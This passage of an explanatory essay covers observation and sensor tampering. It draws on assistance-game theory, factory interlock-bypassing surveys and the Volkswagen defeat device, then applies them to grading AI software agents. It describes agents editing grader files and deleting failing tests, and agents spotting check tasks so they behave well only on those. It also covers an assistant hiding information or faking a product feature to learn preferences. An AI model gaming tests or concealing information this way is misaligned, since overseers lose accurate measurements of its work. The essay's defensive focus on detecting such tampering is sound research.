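Most of the methods described so far try to stop a machine from blocking or altering an observation. As a general rule, this is too strict. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps can sometimes do best by hiding something from her.

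In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. In the partially observable version, each player sees only part of the world, and each can affect what the other sees. The assistant interferes with observation if another available action would have given the person more information, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One signal is more informative than another if she could reproduce the second from the first without knowing the true state, but not the reverse. For example, a sharp photo is more informative than a blurred copy because she could make the copy by blurring the sharp photo.

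Often the best assistant reveals as much as it can. Suppose it installs software on a remote computer whose error log is off, and the installation works half the time. The person it is helping can then do nothing or run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment loses 0.5 points on average, so she does nothing and scores 0. If the assistant turns the log on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and averages 0.5 points. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both play optimally and the assistant knows nothing the person doesn't, it never has to interfere with what the person observes.

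### Three reasons to hide something

The first incentive comes from private information. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work on her computer, but it can't send her a message and can only remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the ones that won't work. If she knows this, she can infer from the shorter list which versions work, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. The incentive to remove individual items disappears if the assistant can tell her which versions work.

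An assistant can also hide things to learn what a person prefers. Suppose she cares a lot about whether a computer has a graphics processor and only a little about the brand of its main processor. If she chooses between two computers without graphics processors, the assistant learns only which brand she prefers. If it falsely makes one appear to have a graphics processor, it can learn how much she values having one, which it needs to know when it later chooses for her. The assistant has no incentive to do this if she uses her choice to encode the preference that matters, which is optimal but implausible, or if she and the assistant can talk to each other.

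Human error provides the third incentive, even when neither side has private information. A person has to choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, choosing each with a probability proportional to exp(value). With the summary, she chooses correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the right setting is worth 7 but only 73% when it is worth 1, and averages 3.86. Hiding the detail therefore helps her slightly, though a person who never made mistakes would do equally well with either.

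### What hiding costs

Emmons and colleagues ran an experiment to measure the trade-off between passing on the assistant's information and destroying the person's. Each of five products is worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number of every product, and the assistant sees the second number of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, choosing those with the lowest second numbers as far as it knows, and the person picks from the rest.

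If she always picks the visible product with the highest first number, the average value of her choice follows from simple probability:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees all five second numbers | Assistant sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

An informed assistant helps a person choose by hiding two or three products. Hiding four amounts to making the choice for her, which ignores what she knows. Emmons and colleagues found the same pattern in 30,000 simulated trials per setting with a person who sometimes chose badly. The more private information the assistant had, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. When the person chose almost at random, hiding four was best.

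### Why a ban on blocking the camera is the wrong rule

To do its work, a robot arm has to block some camera's view of some object. A rule that penalised every blocked view would also penalise reaching into a box, and could teach the arm to avoid the task, much as the force penalty taught the simulated Shadow hand to avoid contact.

The definition of interference suggests a better rule, but it needs adapting for robots. It compares actions with identical effects on the world, and an arm's position is part of the world, so strictly no two poses have the same effect. It is more useful to compare actions that do the task equally well. If an arm can reach a cup equally quickly from either side but blocks the view of the cup only from the right, then only the approach from the right counts as interference.

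The proofs also assume that the assistant shares the person's reward, so it gains from hiding something only if the person gains too. A robot trained on a measured reward, however, can gain from a false score. The theory therefore supports tolerating blocked views during the work but not rewarding them. Scoring the result only after the arm has withdrawn is one way to do this. For example, the 2017 grasping task could have required the robot to carry the ball to a marked spot and let go. Hovering the hand in front of the ball would then have earned no reward, because the ball would not have moved.

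### Workers who bypass machine guards

Factories have dealt with sensor tampering for decades. An interlock is a device, often a switch, that stops a dangerous machine when someone opens its guard. Workers can often defeat one with everyday objects. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the interlock standard ISO 14119, lists coins, keys, adhesive tape and string among the objects that designers should expect people to use.

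Between 2020 and 2022, Germany's statutory accident insurers asked 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, how common it was for machine safeguards to be defeated. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, they estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. These are estimates from people who chose to answer a survey, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

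Stricter rules don't seem to have solved the problem. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed about a thousand experts and examined about 200 machines. They found that over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines were bypassed. The later survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6% of machines. Because one figure counts safeguards and the other counts machines, they don't establish a trend, but neither suggests a large improvement. Most respondents nevertheless believed the practice had declined over the past decade.

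Workers usually bypass a guard to do their job. In the survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task that prompts bypassing, 52.1% setup and 51.1% repair. These tasks often require someone to watch the machine closely while it moves, which is impossible if opening the guard stops the machine. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) lists poor visibility and unreliable safeguards among the most frequent reasons for bypassing. It also cites an earlier review that found 72 possible incentives to bypass.

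The interlock standard therefore treats motive as a design problem, with a chapter titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" and an annex on assessing that motivation. In DGUV's *MaSeM*, a web tool based on the same method, the user lists every task done behind a guard and what a worker would gain on each by defeating the guard, such as higher output or a better view. *Stop manipulation*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, shows the gain rated as none, minor or substantial for each operating mode. If there is an incentive, the designer should remove or reduce it, for example by adding a mode for setup work.

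A sensor that obstructs a robot's task can lead to tampering even when the reward is well chosen. If a program freezes an arm whenever its wrist camera loses sight of the object, and the object always disappears from view just before a grasp, training will favour any trick that prevents the freeze. A separate rule for the last few centimetres of the grasp would remove the obstruction, which a higher penalty for the trick would not do.

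The survey also shows how much depends on the people in charge:

| | Managers tolerate defeating | Managers don't |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Permanently defeated | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies with a resulting accident | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The difference could partly reflect the kind of work these companies do. But more than half of the respondents knew of a superior who was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard, and 21.3% had seen the manufacturer's own staff do it, typically during installation and testing. In some cases the machine arrived with a device for defeating the switch. Similarly, an engineer in a hurry may switch off a robot's sensor check because it causes too many false alarms, and a log that records only the policy's actions would not show this.

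### Cars that passed the test and polluted on the road

In the diesel emissions scandal, the measuring equipment was accurate. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

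The software could detect the test because the test was predictable. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues argue that regulators created the opportunity by standardising the tests and measuring only tailpipe emissions. They wrote a program to search engine software for known defeat devices, and report potential ones in more than 400 of about 900 versions.

The first warning about Volkswagen's cars came from measuring the same pollutant under different conditions. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, a West Virginia University team and the International Council on Clean Transportation produced an analysis in 2014 that cast doubt on how clean the cars were in use. In September 2015, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who analysed the cars' software,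 said that testing on a dynamometer, the rollers that cars drive on in a laboratory, "is just not enough anymore" (UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*).

People wrote this software on purpose, so the case doesn't show that a learner would find the same trick. But training can produce a similar result without anyone intending it. Suppose a robot is learning to assemble parts, and an instrumented part that is always blue measures its contact force. If the force penalty applies only when the robot handles that part, a policy that can see colour may learn to press gently on blue parts and hard on all the others. A fault detector wouldn't catch this, because every force reading would be accurate. Making the instrumented part look like the others would fix the problem.

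Courts and engineers need different definitions of a defeat device. In the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), about 1.6 million claimants alleged that several other carmakers had fitted defeat devices. The court ruled that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better when it senses that feature. It held that weaker controls outside the test were not enough, and it rejected most of the main allegations. It found against a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars, although Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that, according to the judge, the device did not make the controls less effective. The claimants' lawyers called the court's reading of the law much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe, and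 the court found that a different reading would have covered more devices.

A gap between the test and ordinary use makes a measurement just as inaccurate whether somebody planned the gap or training produced it. Intent matters when deciding who is liable, but an engineer should look for the gap first and ask about its cause afterwards.

### Which practices carry over to software agents

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that does computer tasks such as fixing code. Automated tests or a second model often score its work. Like a robot, it can sometimes access the system that scores it, as when language models in *Countdown-Code* cheated by editing a file.

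Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour in machine learning, leaving out most tests staged to provoke misconduct. In one case, a system playing a video game appeared successful because it sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game. They also mention language models that manipulated a labelling system to appear to perform better. They conclude that training on internet-scale data hasn't fixed such failures and can make them worse. These anecdotes show that the problem isn't confined to cameras and force gauges, though they can't show how often it happens.

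**Independent channels** are also useful outside robotics, but a second grader built on the same model as the first is likely to share its mistakes, as the two reward models did when the arm opened the wrong drawer. Tests that the agent has never seen, run on a computer it can't reach, are better. The emissions case suggests measuring the agent's ordinary work as well as its performance in an evaluation.

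Known-answer checks are easier to build in software than on a robot. To check the grader, a team can submit a solution it knows is wrong. If the solution passes, the grader is faulty or someone has altered it. To check the agent, the team can include tasks that have no honest solution, such as code that has to satisfy two contradictory tests. Any pass is a sign of cheating. If an agent would cheat on 5% of such tasks, 60 of them give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

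That calculation assumes the agent treats the impossible tasks like any others. If it can recognise them, it can behave well only on those tasks, as the diesel cars did in the laboratory. Penalising the agent in training for each failed check would make this more likely, because recognising a check would help it avoid the penalty.

**Records of changes** work better for software than for most physical sensors. A program can compute a fingerprint of each file the grader uses, which is a short code that changes if the file does, and compare the fingerprints before and after each attempt. A bent camera mount has no such fingerprint. The agent must not be able to edit the record, and the record should also cover changes made by developers, since the factory survey found that some managers and manufacturers knew about or took part in defeating safeguards.

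An unchanged grader can still give a false score. If an agent must write a program that sorts lists, and the tests always use the same three lists, a program that stores the three correct answers will pass without sorting anything. The grader's fingerprints will all still match.

**Removing the gain** from tampering carries over most directly. If the tests' fingerprints don't match, the training program can restore the original tests and score the agent's work again, so the agent gains nothing by editing them. Under the interlock standard, the agent should also have a legitimate way to deal with an obstacle. For example, an agent that can only pass or fail has a reason to tamper with a broken test.

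Suppose a pass earns 1 point, and the program catches cheating 70% of the time and scores it 0. Cheating then earns 0.3 points on average. If reporting a broken test earns 0.4, an agent earns more by reporting than by cheating. But an agent with a 35% chance of solving a difficult task honestly would also earn more by falsely reporting it as broken. Somebody therefore has to check the reports, or at least a random sample, and give points only for the true ones.

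### Where the comparison fails

Physical laws link the readings of a robot's sensors. If the speed reading is 0.5 m/s for ten seconds, the robot should have moved 5 m, which a camera, a wheel encoder or a tape measure can check. Nobody has to design these links, and a robot can't change them. An exploit that inflates the speed reading must also corrupt the position reading, or the two will disagree.

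Many measures of software have no such link between measurements. If a grader gives an essay 0.9 for clarity, that score doesn't determine any other number. If an agent deletes a failing test, the pass rate rises and nothing else has to change. Adding more graders doesn't create the link. The theorem on how many corrupted sensors a program can identify assumes known equations that connect every sensor to the state of the machine, and no equation connects a grader's score to the quality of an essay.

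The same is true of many social measures. The safety specialists' estimates of how many guards workers had bypassed could all have been wrong in the same direction. The question could still be answered because someone could walk into a factory and look at the machines, as the researchers did in the 2006 study. Road measurements provided the same kind of check on the diesel cars. Advice, teaching and research are harder to check in this way. Later results, such as whether a repaired program still works after a month, can help, but they arrive slowly and depend on many other things.

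Some software does have strict links between its parts. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears in two accounts, so changing only one entry unbalances the books. A proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof and rejects any invalid step, however confidently it is worded. But neither method checks whether its inputs are right, so the books can balance even if they include an invented sale, and a correct proof can be of the wrong theorem.

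A program can copy a software agent's entire working environment, restore the original tests and run everything again, which cannot be done with a physical robot. Luo and colleagues had to use a simulator to do the equivalent for the drawers. When a measure cannot be checked against a physical law, an exact rerun on a clean copy is often the best substitute. The rerun checks only that nobody changed the test, so someone still has to judge whether the test measures the right thing.
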